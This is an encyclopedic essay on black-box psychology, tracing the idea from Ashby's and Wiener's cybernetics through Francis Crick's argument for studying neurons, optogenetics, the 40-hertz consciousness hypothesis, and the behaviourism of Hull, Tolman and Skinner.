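# Black-box psychology and the case for studying the internal mechanisms of minds

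## What it means to treat a mind as a black box

A black box is a system that an investigator studies only through its inputs and outputs, whether or not its internals are known. Black-box psychology studies people and animals this way. Researchers record what a subject encounters and how it responds, then look for laws connecting the two without describing what happens in the brain. Much of twentieth-century psychology took this approach, some of it on principle. Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson and later studied the brain, complained that psychologists and philosophers were leaving out the mechanisms that produce behavior. The dispute is older than Crick, and it now extends to artificial neural networks, where engineers can read every internal number. Much of the dispute is about whether a given method can predict what a system will do, control it, or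 explain why it behaves as it does.

### Inputs, outputs and what lies between

An input is any outside influence on the system that the investigator chooses to track, such as a voltage, a tone played to a rat or a question put to a patient. An output is anything the system does that the investigator records. The choice matters because every real system is subject to far more influences, and does far more things, than anyone could list. A psychologist who records only a rat's turns in a maze is in effect studying a different box from a colleague who also records its pulse.

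An internal state is a condition inside the system that, together with the present input, fixes or influences what it does next. A pocket calculator shows why anyone needs the idea. Press 3, +, 4 and the display reads 4. Press 3, ×, 4 and it reads 4 again. Now press the equals key in each case, and one display changes to 7 and the other to 12. The display was the same and the key was the same, so something inside must have differed, in this case the operation waiting to be carried out. Write $x$ for the present input, $s$ for the internal state and $y$ for the output, and a system of this kind obeys two rules:

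$$y = g(s, x), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = f(s, x).$$

The black-box investigator sees $x$ and $y$, never sees $s$, and has to work out what can be worked out about $f$ and $g$.

A mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon (philosophers have several rival definitions). In the calculator, the parts include the key contacts, the cells that store digits, a circuit that adds, and a driver that lights the display. Inferring an internal state is much easier than describing a mechanism. The experiment with the equals key establishes that the calculator holds a pending operation, but not where or how it does so.

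### From metal housings to cybernetics

The first black boxes were literally black boxes. The Wordorigins entry *black box* (2020) collects newspaper and magazine uses from the 1930s and 1940s in which the phrase means the metal housing of an electronic device. The devices include the keyboard used to steer the crewless target ship USS Utah from a destroyer, a police radio transmitter, and the computing gunsight of the B-17 bomber. The gunner turned a dial and pressed a trigger without needing to understand what was inside the housing. After the war, engineers kept the phrase for devices that people could use in this way, whatever their colour.

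In an early example of the newer sense, Ryder and Kircher (1949), in *Some Circuit Aspects of the Transistor*, proposed treating the transistor, then a recent invention, as a black box and determining its performance from electrical measurements at its terminals. Any device with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would do the same job in a circuit. Psychologists had already noticed that their own position was similar. In a 1944 letter, the experimental psychologist Edwin Boring described the brain as a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it.

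In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, turned the engineers' habit into a general theory. He was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of his examples was a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had gone wrong. Someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the same kind of problem faced a clinician testing the speech of a patient with brain damage and a psychologist watching a rat in a maze.

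The method begins with a long record of inputs and outputs, which Ashby called a protocol. Suppose the box has a lever with two positions, α and β, and a dial that can read f, g, h or j. The experimenter moves the lever about, at random if need be, and writes down lever and dial at each step. In Ashby's example seventeen readings give sixteen transitions, and sorting them yields this table of what the dial reads next:

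| Lever now | Dial now f | Dial now g | Dial now h | Dial now j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | no observation | h | f |

Whenever a combination of lever and dial was repeated, the same reading followed. The box is therefore predictable, at least in the recorded trials, and the experimenter found this without any theory of its contents. If the repeats had disagreed, the experimenter could have looked for further variables that make the behaviour regular, or settled for predicting averages.

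The table has a gap because the dial read g only once, at the start, and no entry leads back to g. Moving the lever can't fill that gap. Animals that learn present the same difficulty. Nobody can return a trained rat to its untrained condition, so the psychologist takes a fresh rat and assumes that it resembles the old one in the respects that matter.

Ashby held that everything an experimenter can learn from a black box, with its inputs and outputs fixed, is a rearrangement of the record. Because the record includes the past, this is less restrictive than it sounds. Ashby describes visiting a friend whose dog rushes to a corner and cringes when a car goes by, which the friend explains by saying that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Neither of them can see the trace the accident left in the dog's brain, but they can predict the dog's behaviour just as well from the accident itself,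 so long as it corresponds reliably to that trace. Similarly, anyone who has watched the earlier keystrokes can predict what a calculator's equals key will do. Such input-output explanations relate behaviour to stimuli and past history and leave out the parts that connect them.

Ashby went further and concluded that memory is only partly a property of the system, because an observer who could see the trace would not need to mention the past. That seems too strong, since the accident could make no difference now unless something in the dog had changed. The observer's access to the system determines only which of the two, the accident or the trace, they can cite.

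Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, set a "white box" beside the black one: a circuit whose structure the engineer knows because the engineer built it to a plan. The preface to the 1961 edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) describes how to make white boxes imitate a black one. Feed the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a bank of white boxes. Multiply the output $w_n$ of each white box by the output $y$ of the black box, and average the product over time. The average is the weight $c_n$ which that white box should have in the copy:

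$$c_n = \overline{y\,w_n}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_n c_n w_n.$$

The method works because the engineer picks white boxes for which the product of any two different outputs averages to zero, so each weight can be found independently of the others. With enough terms, the assembly $\hat{y}$ performs the same operation as the black box, and feedback can make it adjust its own weights. But Wiener remarked that the assembly's internal structure may be vastly different from the black box's. An engineer could therefore predict the black box's output very well without having learned anything about its wiring.

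The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge set out a general form of the approach in *A General Black Box Theory* (1963). In his theory, the response is a functional of the stimulus, which means that the output depends on the whole course of the input, not just its value at one instant. The worked cases are a box that passes its input on perfectly, one that damps it and one that amplifies it. The theory applies to physical, biological and social systems. Bunge called it superficial, which he meant as a description, because it is concerned with neither the structure of the box nor the nature of the stimuli and responses. This is also why it is so general. An equation for amplification, for example, fits both a vacuum tube and a transistor because it refers to neither.

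Black-box theories differ from theories that add variables for what happens inside a system. Classical thermodynamics relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, all of which an experimenter can measure from outside. Kinetic theory derives the same relations from the motion of molecules, and because molecules take up room, it also helps explain why the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure. Stimulus-response psychology resembles thermodynamics in relating quantities that can be measured from outside, but nobody has yet fully developed its counterpart to kinetic theory.

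### Prediction, control and explanation

Predicting a system means stating its output in advance, controlling it means producing a chosen output, and explaining it means showing why it gives one output rather than another. Whether explaining a system requires describing its parts is one of the main points in dispute. Writers on the mind often move between these aims without saying so, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at all three.

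Predicting, controlling and explaining something are different abilities, and people can have one without another. Astronomers predicted eclipses long before anyone had a sound theory of why the planets and the moon move as they do, and no one has ever controlled an eclipse. A child learns to open a door by its handle without knowing about the latch inside.

Control can succeed even when it is based on a model that predicts badly. For example, a water tank with level $h$ and inflow $u$ might leak faster as the level rises, so that $dh/dt = u - h$. An engineer who has overlooked the leak believes that $dh/dt = u$. For a steady inflow of 1, the engineer predicts that the water will rise forever, but it settles at a level of 1. The engineer then installs a regulator that adds water in proportion to the shortfall from a target $r$, with $u = 100(r - h)$. The mistaken model implies that the level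 will settle at $r$, while the real level settles at $100r/101$, about one per cent short. The regulator works almost as well with the leak as it would without it, so its success is hardly any evidence that the tank does not leak.

Identifying a mind's mechanism also requires more evidence than getting a particular output from it. A single input that produces the output is enough for the second aim, even if others would also work, but the first requires ruling out every other mechanism that would have produced the same observations.

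### The calculator with a broken part

A pocket calculator can be treated as a black box and described by a complete table of keys pressed and digits shown. For an eight-digit machine, the additions alone would fill $10^{16}$ rows, so in practice people use the rules of arithmetic, which compress the table. Both the table and the rules predict the display very well. They also let people control it, since anyone who wants the display to read 56 can find a sequence of keys that produces it.

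Now suppose one component fails. If it is the middle bar of a display digit, an 8 will look like a 0, but 1 and 7 will look the same as before. If the adding circuit loses the carry from its lowest binary place, 1 + 1 will give 0, but 1 + 2 will still give 3. A calculator that multiplies by repeated addition will then get many products wrong, while one that looks up products of single digits in a stored list may still give 42 for 6 × 7. All these machines could have had the same table of inputs and outputs while they worked, so nobody could have used it to tell which of these failures to expect.

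A defender of the black-box method could count the damage as one more input and extend the table, since Ashby's remedy for failed predictions was to take more variables into account. An investigator can draw up a table for each broken calculator, but only after observing how it behaves. To list "failure of the adding circuit" as an input beforehand, the investigator has to know that there is an adding circuit. To test the effect of that failure, the investigator has to open the case and disable the circuit while leaving the rest alone. Deliberately changing one part to see what else changes is an intervention on the inside, and the system is then no longer a black box. A shopkeeper adding up a bill has no need for any of this unless the calculator gives a wrong total.

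### Cannot be known, need not be known, does not matter

People treat minds as black boxes for different reasons. Some think the inside cannot be known. Ashby gave the most sweeping form of this argument, claiming that all real objects are black boxes, even a bicycle, because the ultimate links between pedal and wheel are forces between atoms, which no rider sees. If this were a reason not to study brains, it would also be a reason not to study how a bicycle works. Yet a rider who cannot see those forces can still see that the chain has come off, which is enough to explain why the wheel does not turn. Ashby also made a more modest claim, that a psychologist cannot see the events in a patient's brain during a session. This was true in 1956, but it depends on the instruments available, and better ones can make it false.

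Others hold that we don't need to know what is inside. The engineers took this position on designing circuits with transistors, and B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, took a similar view of behaviour. He thought its causes in the organism's environment and history were enough to predict and control it. This is a claim about what is enough for a particular purpose, so it fails if the outside variables leave some of the relevant behaviour unpredicted, as they do with the damaged calculator.

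One can go further and treat a system as a black box when its inside is known but irrelevant to the question asked. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of a city as a source of pollution. Anyone can look at the chimneys, but the amount of fuel entering the city is enough to estimate its carbon dioxide emissions. Ryder and Kircher were partly in this position, since they thought the workings of the transistor were reasonably well understood but found that practical calculations often didn't need them. Functionalist philosophers say something comparable about the mind when they define a mental state by its causal role rather than by what it is made of. Claims of irrelevance hold only for a given question, and the chimneys would matter to someone trying to find out which street has the worst air.

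Evidence against one of these positions may therefore leave the others unaffected. Brain scans count against the claim that the inside of a mind cannot be examined, but not against functionalism. Functionalists accept that brains can be examined and deny only that a brain's material determines what a belief or a pain is.

### Introspection

People can also observe their own thoughts and feelings through introspection, which provides evidence distinct from both behaviour and the study of internal parts. Introspection seems to reveal something inside, such as a toothache, an intention or a tune running through the head, but it does not reveal the mechanism behind it. No one discovered neurons by introspection, and Aristotle, despite much reflection, placed the centre of sensation in the heart.

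To everyone except the person introspecting, an introspective report is an output. Ashby counted a psychiatric interview as an ordinary black-box record, with questions as inputs and answers as outputs. A researcher can therefore record a patient's report of pain as behavior without assuming it is accurate. Using the same report as evidence of an internal state requires assuming that the patient has access to the state and describes it correctly. Introspection alone cannot confirm that assumption, so the researcher has to check it against the patient's other behavior or against measurements of the brain.

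## Crick's argument for looking inside the brain

Francis Crick began studying the brain in 1976, at sixty, when he moved from Cambridge to the Salk Institute in California. He worked as a theorist, reading other people's experiments and proposing new ones. He criticized the black-box approach in the *Scientific American* article *Thinking about the Brain* (1979), in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, and in the book *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994). Over those fifteen years his targets shifted somewhat, from psychologists in general to cognitive scientists and philosophers, but his reasoning stayed much the same.

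### The argument in four steps

1. Psychologists record what goes into the brain and what comes out, and try to deduce the structure and operation of whatever lies between.
2. That can work when the box is simple.
3. The brain is not simple, and with a complicated box several rival theories end up fitting the same results equally well.
4. Anyone who wants to know which theory is true therefore has to go inside and study neurons.

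The first step is close to Crick's wording in 1979, which Kaplish (2016) quotes in an essay for the Wellcome Library. The remark about simple boxes comes from the interview. Horgan (2024) reports in *Francis Crick’s Depressing Hypothesis* that Crick said that if the box is complicated, "the chances of you getting the right answer are rather small".

Rival theories make the chances of finding the right one small. *Francis Crick's Legacy for Neuroscience* (Siegel and Callaway, 2004) quotes a 1988 memoir in which Crick wrote that the really difficult problems in biology are those with an almost infinite number of plausible answers, which researchers must painstakingly tell apart.

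A drawing that Crick showed Horgan can illustrate the difficulty. It looks like a vase one moment and two facing profiles the next, although the drawing itself doesn't change. A psychologist could ask hundreds of people to press a key at each switch. The timings might fit a theory in which the brain cells that favour the vase gradually tire until the cells that favour the profiles take over. But the same timings might fit equally well a theory in which no cells tire and random fluctuations cause the switch. Recording from the cells would help to decide between the theories, because only the first implies that the firing of the cells that favour the current image should weaken steadily before each switch.

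Someone who wants only to predict the switches can use whichever theory is easier to calculate with. Crick's conclusion follows only for people who want to know the mechanism. Even for them, he had to assume that useful outside experiments on the brain run out too early, because two theories that fit every result so far may still disagree about an experiment nobody has tried, and that experiment might also need only a drawing and a key. For some kinds of system, mathematicians have proved that no outside test can distinguish the rival theories. Crick seems to have known that his assumption about the brain was a bet. In the filmed interview *Interest in the brain generates many questionable theories*, he said that people could call an approach a waste of time only once they had the right answers, and that until then such a judgement was just somebody's opinion.

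The argument also leaves open whether to study whole brain regions, small circuits, single neurons or the molecules in them. In a talk at Stanford, Crick (1980) called it an important question at what level one should go in and hope to find some simplicity. In *Representing Grandma*, a review of Crick's 1994 book, Steven Rose remarked that one might have expected a molecular biologist to start with the brain's chemistry, but Crick had skipped it to work with physiologists and computer modellers. David Marr, who spent April 1979 at the Salk Institute discussing vision with Crick, thought that researchers also needed a theory of what the visual system computes.

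### Philosophers and introspection

Crick also thought philosophers had made little real progress because they were "looking at the system from outside". In the 1994 passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Francis Crick*, he granted that they were right to look for fallacies and for better ways of seeing the problem. But he thought their outside view made them use the wrong idiom, by which he meant ordinary words for mental life and the vocabulary of digital computers. Many philosophers and psychologists considered it premature to think about neurons. Crick replied that, on the contrary, it was premature to describe how the brain works from a black-box study alone.

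Crick still saw a place for high-level descriptions. He expected that once scientists understood the brain, they would produce approximate accounts of perception and thought that were more correct and more compact than what he called "fuzzy folk notions". So the disagreement was partly about whether to study the brain first, and partly about whether present-day concepts would survive that work.

The charge fits some philosophers better than others. Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2003) report that Daniel Dennett told them neurons "are not my department". But as Rose pointed out, Patricia Churchland and Christine Skarda had moved into neuroscience laboratories by 1994. Crick credited Churchland with two additions to his theory of free will.

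Crick objected to introspection because he thought it gives people misleading evidence about the inside of the brain, whereas his complaint about black-box psychologists was that they have too little. "Our capacity for deceiving ourselves about the operation of our brain is almost limitless," he wrote in 1979, mainly because we can report only a minute fraction of what goes on there. He blamed this for what he regarded as two thousand barren years of philosophy. In 1991 he demonstrated the point by picking up a pen. He told Horgan that a great deal of computation prepares the movement, but the person is aware only of a decision, not of what produced it. His 1994 book adds that people who try to explain their own choices sometimes get the reason right, sometimes don't know it, and often make one up without noticing.

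Crick did not apply this strictly. He would have had to give up on consciousness altogether, because reports are the main evidence of what anyone is conscious of. At Stanford he said that if all humans were blind and monkeys could see, scientists would have an awful job working out what sort of thing a monkey sees. In 2003 he and Koch recommended running experiments on monkeys and people in parallel, because electrodes are easier to justify in monkeys, while people can say what they saw. Reports of experience helped him decide what needed explaining, but he denied that they could supply the explanation.

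### Whom the description fits

The National Library of Medicine's biographical essay *From Molecular Biology to Neurobiology, 1976-2004* presents Crick's case mainly as one against behaviourists, who considered the workings of the brain irrelevant to the study of behaviour. But his 1979 argument hardly applies to a strict behaviourist like Skinner, who was not trying to deduce the structure inside the box. Hearing that several theories of that structure fit his data equally well would have given Skinner another reason to ignore them all.

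The argument applies much better to cognitive psychologists, who propose internal processes. For instance, they propose that a person holds a list in memory and searches it, and they test this against reaction times and errors. Crick knew this. According to Anthony Campbell's review of *What Mad Pursuit*, Crick's 1988 memoir, he described cognitive scientists as modelling the mental processes they postulate and running the model on a computer to see whether it works as expected. He still said that they treated the brain as a black box, and by the definition used here he was right, because all their evidence came from inputs and outputs. But their theories are about internal processes, so it would be wrong to accuse them of offering only input-output explanations.

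Crick could fairly object when modellers went from "this program behaves like a person" to "people work like this program". The conclusion doesn't follow, because Wiener's assembly of white boxes copies a black box's output with quite different wiring. According to the National Library of Medicine, it seemed to Crick that modellers had little interest in finding out how closely their models matched nature. Rose, who was otherwise no ally of Crick's, similarly described cognitive psychologists as "happy to disregard the brain's innards", and quoted Margaret Boden's summary of the corresponding view in artificial intelligence: "You don't need brains to be brainy."

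Crick's reply was practical. In a 1994 passage quoted in the review *So what is the Astonishing Hypothesis?*, he asked, "Why not look inside the black box and observe how its components behave?" He thought it made no sense to tackle a very hard problem with one hand tied behind one's back. This claim is weaker than the four-step argument, since it implies only that neural evidence is worth having alongside behavioural evidence. It is also easier to accept, because a cognitive psychologist could grant it without conceding that behavioural evidence must fail.

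### The comparison with genetics

Crick drew his favourite support for the argument from the history of genetics, his old subject. For decades, geneticists studied heredity almost entirely from the outside. They crossed plants or flies, counted the kinds of offspring, and inferred genes that nobody had seen.

They got a surprisingly long way. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in New York, worked out the order of several genes along one chromosome of the fruit fly. When a female makes eggs, her paired chromosomes can exchange segments. Two genes that lie far apart will often end up on different sides of an exchange, and two that lie close together rarely will, so the percentage of offspring with a new combination of traits gives a measure of distance. Of any three genes, the two that come apart most often must be the outer ones. Sturtevant took one per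 cent of new combinations as his unit and obtained these figures:

| Pair of genes | New combinations |
|---|---|
| Yellow body and white eyes | 1.0% |
| White eyes and vermilion eyes | 29.7% |
| Vermilion eyes and miniature wings | 3.0% |
| Vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings | 26.9% |

Adding up the distances from one end puts yellow at 0, white at 1.0, vermilion at 30.7, miniature at 33.7 and rudimentary at 57.6. A sixth gene, for eosin eyes, had the same position as white. Yellow and rudimentary should therefore lie 57.6 units apart, but when Sturtevant counted that pair directly, he found only 37.6 per cent new combinations. He explained that two exchanges can occur over a long stretch, and the second puts the outer genes back together, so the count misses both.

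Sturtevant inferred this hidden structure from outside evidence, and later work confirmed it. His percentages came from breeding alone, but microscopists had already seen chromosomes pair up and cross one another, which gave him more reason to read the percentages as positions on a physical thread. His inference was therefore not quite pure black-box work.

Breeding experiments could not show how a cell copies a gene. Sturtevant's counts would have been the same under any accurate copying procedure. The structure of DNA that Watson and Crick published in 1953 immediately suggested a mechanism. DNA has two strands, and the chemical bases on them pair in a fixed way, adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine. Each strand therefore determines the other, so if the strands separate and each gains a new partner, the result is two copies of the original. But as Crick and Koch later pointed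 out, no one could have foreseen from the structure that replication usually starts with a short stretch of RNA, which the cell then removes and replaces with DNA. Biologists had to find that out by experiment.

The comparison supports Crick, with a qualification he made himself. "We had to know about genes, and what genes did," he told Horgan, before finding the molecules could settle the matter. At Stanford he called Mendel's laws a high-level discovery that owed nothing to knowledge of molecules, and thought it was partly luck that they were so simple. Geneticists had to go inside eventually, he said, because "you can't prove things" once they get too complex. A psychologist could accept all of this and reply that psychology has not yet found its equivalent of Mendel's laws, so the work from outside is still the urgent part. Genetics needed both stages, but its history doesn't show which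 stage another science has reached.

Like psychologists, Watson and Crick relied on indirect evidence when they inferred the structure of DNA. *Doing Someone Else's Crossword*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of a recent Crick biography, describes how they spent five weeks building models by what they called trial and error, using the known ratios of the bases, published bond angles, and the symmetry of the crystals. But their evidence came from the molecule itself, and it ruled out nearly every rival model.

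In the Stanford talk, Crick also made a less encouraging comparison. He said molecular biology had moved fast partly because researchers could purify an enzyme and find that it still worked much as it had in the cell. A neuron taken out of the visual cortex would not behave as it does among its neighbours. In this respect he thought the brain resembled protein folding, a problem that molecular biologists had made progress by ignoring, in which a great many parts act on one another at once. He would have liked a computer program that takes in the sequence of amino acids and gives out the folded shape. AlphaFold, a neural network from the company DeepMind, did this for a large share of proteins from 2020 onwards. It learned from proteins whose shapes were already known and did not follow the physics of folding step by step. Learning from inputs and outputs therefore worked very well for prediction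 on one of Crick's own examples of a hard problem, though it left open much about how the folding happens.

### Three methods that Crick asked for

If studying neurons was necessary, it was also barely possible in 1979. No anatomist knew how many neurons send signals to any given cell. Crick asked for three methods, which Siegel and Callaway list:

- a way to stain all the connections to a single neuron;
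- a way to inactivate all neurons of just one type, "leaving the others more or less unaltered";
- a way to stain each area of the cortex differently, so that anatomists could see how many areas there are, how big each one is and how it connects to the others.

The article had little effect at first. In the mid-1980s Crick was still urging Siegel to think about destroying single types of neuron, and the only tool either of them could imagine was some kind of killer antibody. In 1999 Crick brought molecular biologists and neuroscientists together at the Salk Institute and told them it was time to get serious.

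Of Crick's requests, researchers have most fully met the one for control over a single type of neuron, using optogenetics. Certain microbes make proteins that move charged particles across the cell membrane when struck by light. Researchers put the gene for such a protein into an animal's neurons, along with a genetic switch that only the chosen type of cell turns on, and deliver light to the brain through a thin optical fibre. The conference abstract *Optogenetics*, which opens with Crick's request, describes two of these proteins. Neurons with channelrhodopsin-2 fire when light reaches them, with millisecond precision, while neurons with halorhodopsin, a chloride pump, stop firing under yellow light. Crick had asked only for a way to switch cells off, but neuroscientists can now also switch them on, in freely moving mammals. Biologists had known of one protein in this family since 1971,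 eight years before Crick's article, but nobody used channelrhodopsin to make neurons fire until 2005.

In 2007, Antoine Adamantidis and colleagues at Stanford used the method to make a small group of cells in the mouse brain, which produce the signalling chemical hypocretin, sensitive to light. When they stimulated these cells in sleeping mice, the mice became more likely to wake. A psychologist watching from outside could have recorded every noise that wakes a mouse without learning that these cells are involved. The experiment shows that the cells influence waking, but not how their signal causes it or what else contributes. Researchers can also target a type of neuron only if they know a genetic marker for it, and in 2003 Crick and Koch complained that very little work had been done on cell types in the cortex for two decades, mainly for lack of money.

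Progress on Crick's other requests has been uneven. Siegel and Callaway expected in 2004 that viruses would soon help to trace connections, and in 2007 Callaway's group described a modified rabies virus that spreads from a chosen neuron to the cells that connect directly to it and then stops. It labels many of those cells, but not all. Crick had used mapping the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain as his example of asking for the impossible, but The New York Times (2025) reported that researchers had mapped that much of a mouse's brain, using microscopes. His request for a separate stain for each cortical area seems not to have been met directly. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues divided each half of the human cortex into 180 areas, but they used several kinds of brain scan rather than a stain, and those scans are far too coarse to follow single nerve fibres.

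### The 40-hertz hypothesis

In 1990 Crick and Koch applied the neural approach to consciousness. Different parts of the visual system respond to an object's shape, colour and movement, yet people see one object. Crick and Koch proposed that the neurons responding to the same object fire in step, about forty times a second, and that this shared rhythm might correspond to what a person is aware of at that moment. When someone looks at the ambiguous drawing, one set of neurons would fire together when the person sees the vase, and another set when the person sees the profiles.

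The idea drew on recordings by Wolf Singer and other physiologists, who had found neurons in weakly connected regions firing in synchrony. Crick was cautious about it from early on. In 1991 he called it "a good, brave, first attempt" to Horgan and doubted that it would prove right. He also acknowledged that the best evidence for the oscillations came from anaesthetised cats. If the rhythm occurs in an unconscious animal, it can't be enough for consciousness on its own.

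In 2003 Crick and Koch withdrew the claim, writing that they no longer thought synchronised firing was a sufficient condition for awareness. They now thought that groups of neurons compete, and that firing in step probably helps a newly forming group to win. Someone looking at a single bar in an empty field might therefore show no synchrony, because nothing competes with the bar, and a group that has already won might stay active without synchrony. So Crick and Koch also no longer expected to find the rhythm in every case of awareness.

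It is to the proposal's credit that its inventors could give it up on evidence, and no record of key presses could have tested it directly. But the episode also counts against the last step of Crick's argument, if he meant that looking inside the brain would settle matters. After more than a decade of work, Crick and Koch still listed a sustained high rate of firing, synchrony, bursts, and the activity of special types of cell as possible marks of conscious activity. Rival theories had survived the study of the brain as well as the study of behavior. Finding which neural activity accompanies an experience leaves open which activity produces it, and Crick and Koch hoped that the order of events in time would help to separate the two. Crick had admitted in 1988 that he had yet to produce a theory of the brain that was both novel and able to explain many disconnected facts convincingly.

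### Rose's objections

The "astonishing hypothesis" of the 1994 book is that a person's joys, memories and sense of identity are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells". Rose, a neurobiologist, thought only a dualist would flatly deny this and few scientists would find it astonishing. He asked what "no more than" meant. It might mean that a sentence such as "he is depressed" can be translated into one about neurons and hormones, and it might also mean that people should eventually stop using the original sentence. Rose noted that Crick backed away from any such clear-cut statement when he lectured in London.

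Rose also found Crick's idea of consciousness too narrow, since it amounted to visual awareness as opposed to sleep or death. He gave the example of a man who is neither asleep nor dead but is unconscious of his motive for hiding his voting intentions from a canvasser. Rose argued that this state comes from the man's life history and his dealings with other people, and that a theory that places consciousness entirely in the head leaves these out.

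Part of this objection can be answered, because a life history acts through the traces it leaves, as with Ashby's friend's dog, and many of those traces are in the brain. The part about other people is harder to dismiss. From the firing of the man's neurons alone, one cannot tell whether he is reacting to a canvasser or a salesman without also knowing who was at the door and what an election is. Rose still supported looking inside the brain. He wanted neuroscientists to study the neurons and the person's surroundings together, and he called the idea that synchronised firing binds perceptions together the best working hypothesis then available for a major aspect of brain function.

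## Why behaviourists left internal causes out

Behaviourism is a family of views that say psychology should study behaviour and explain it without ultimately appealing to inner mental causes. It dominated experimental psychology from about the 1920s to the 1950s, especially in the United States. Crick's argument hardly applies to behaviourists such as Skinner, who had reasons for not asking what is inside the box. Behaviourists also disagreed about how much of the inside to leave out, so an argument that refutes one behaviourist's view often doesn't apply to another's.

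### Evidence, explanation and meaning

Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, defines methodological behaviourism as the doctrine that psychology must rest on publicly observable data rather than introspection. John B. Watson, who named the movement in 1913, had a practical reason for this rule. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* recounts, introspective psychologists trained observers to report the elements of their own experience, but laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. They disagreed, for instance, about whether anyone ever has a thought without an image. Ivan Pavlov's experiments on salivating dogs avoided this problem because anyone could measure the saliva.

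Skinner's radical behaviourism holds that psychologists should explain behaviour by causes outside the organism or in its past. Skinner accepted that people think and feel, but he counted thinking and feeling as more behaviour to be explained. Behaviour analysts still hold this view. *Technological Tactics of an Avian Assassin* (2025), a post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, treats peace, love and understanding as effects that do not cause anything else a person does.

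Logical behaviourism is the philosophical view that mental words describe how people tend to act. On this view, saying that someone believes it is raining means, for example, that they will tend to take an umbrella. The philosopher Carl Hempel once claimed that every meaningful psychological statement could be translated into statements about physical behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* uses a dental appointment to illustrate the main difficulty. Someone who believes the appointment is at two will turn up at two only if they also want to keep it, so defining the belief by behaviour requires another mental word, "want". Functionalists later avoided the problem by letting the definition of one mental state mention others.

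One can accept the rule about evidence without accepting the other two views. Cognitive psychologists use only publicly observable data but still propose hidden processes. Gallistel reports that nearly all experimental psychologists now accept methodological behaviourism, while radical behaviourism is in decline.

Watson excluded consciousness from psychology, but he speculated about the inside of the body. He suggested that thinking is silent talking, done with the muscles of the vocal tract. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare while a machine kept him breathing. Afterwards he said he had been thinking clearly throughout. Watson could have dismissed this as introspection, but Smith also recalled what his colleagues had said and done, and they could check those memories.

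### Hull's and Tolman's intervening variables

Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, the leading behaviourists of the 1930s and 1940s, put intervening variables between stimulus and response. In Hull's theory one such variable was habit strength, the strength of the connection between a stimulus and a response. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* gives his formula, in which $N$ is the number of rewarded trials and $i$ depends on how fast the individual animal learns:

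$$H = 1 - 10^{-iN}.$$

If $i = 0.05$, habit strength is 0.11 after one rewarded trial, 0.72 after eleven and 0.99 after forty. Hull multiplied habit strength by drive, which rises with needs such as hunger, to get the tendency to respond. A well-trained rat that has just eaten may therefore not run the maze, because its drive is close to zero even though its habit is strong.

Hull's variables depended on things an experimenter could count, such as rewarded trials and hours without food. Tolman went further and proposed that a rat builds a "cognitive-like map of the environment" from what it encounters and uses it to choose a route. Neither psychologist was describing neurons.

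It was often unclear whether such a variable was a summary of data or a claim about something inside the animal. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl (1948) complained that Hull used "symbolic constructs", "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" as roughly equivalent terms. They proposed keeping "intervening variable" for a quantity that merely summarises observations, and "hypothetical construct" for something that is supposed to exist. A physiologist who finds nothing in the brain corresponding to habit strength may have refuted Hull if habit strength is a hypothetical construct, but not if it is an intervening variable.

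Skinner thought that the strength of a reflex depended on conditions other than the stimulus, such as hours without food. He called these conditions "third variables", while Tolman called them "intervening". The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 10* quotes Skinner's remark that this may have been where his own science diverged from what would become cognitive psychology.

### Skinner's causal chain

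Skinner made his case against inner causes in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), in the chapter now available as the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Why Organisms Behave* (2014). His example was a person with a glass of water in front of them. An experimenter can make drinking more likely by withholding water beforehand, heating the room or putting salt in the person's food, and can make it very unlikely by getting the person to drink a lot first. Skinner questioned whether it helps to add that the person drinks because they are thirsty.

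If "thirsty" means only that a person tends to drink, then saying they drink because they are thirsty just repeats what it was supposed to explain. If it refers to an inner state, then an environmental cause $E$, such as going without water, produces the inner state $I$, thirst, which produces the behaviour $B$, drinking. Skinner asked how anyone knows that the inner state is present. An observer who infers thirst from the drinking cannot then use it to explain the drinking, and one who infers it from the hours without water needs to know those hours anyway. The usual way to make an animal thirsty is to deprive it of water or feed it salt, so anyone who wants to produce drinking still has to change $E$.

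In probabilities, the chain is a sum over the possible inner states:

$$P(B\mid E) = \sum_I P(B\mid I)\,P(I\mid E).$$

This holds if $E$ affects $B$ only through $I$, so that once the inner state is fixed, its history makes no further difference to $B$. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses the same equation for a belief that comes between an animal's situation and its action.

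Suppose that 90 per cent of rats deprived of water for a day are thirsty, compared with 20 per cent of rats with free access to it, and that 80 per cent of thirsty rats drink within a minute, compared with 10 per cent of rats that are not thirsty. Then 73 per cent of the deprived rats will drink within a minute ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$), as will 24 per cent of the others. A behaviourist can get both figures by counting the rats that drink, without mentioning thirst. The counts would be the same if deprivation made every rat thirsty, free access made none thirsty, and thirsty and non-thirsty rats drank 73 and 24 per cent of the time. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, concludes that we cannot even tell from the frequencies of one stimulus and one response whether there is an intervening variable.

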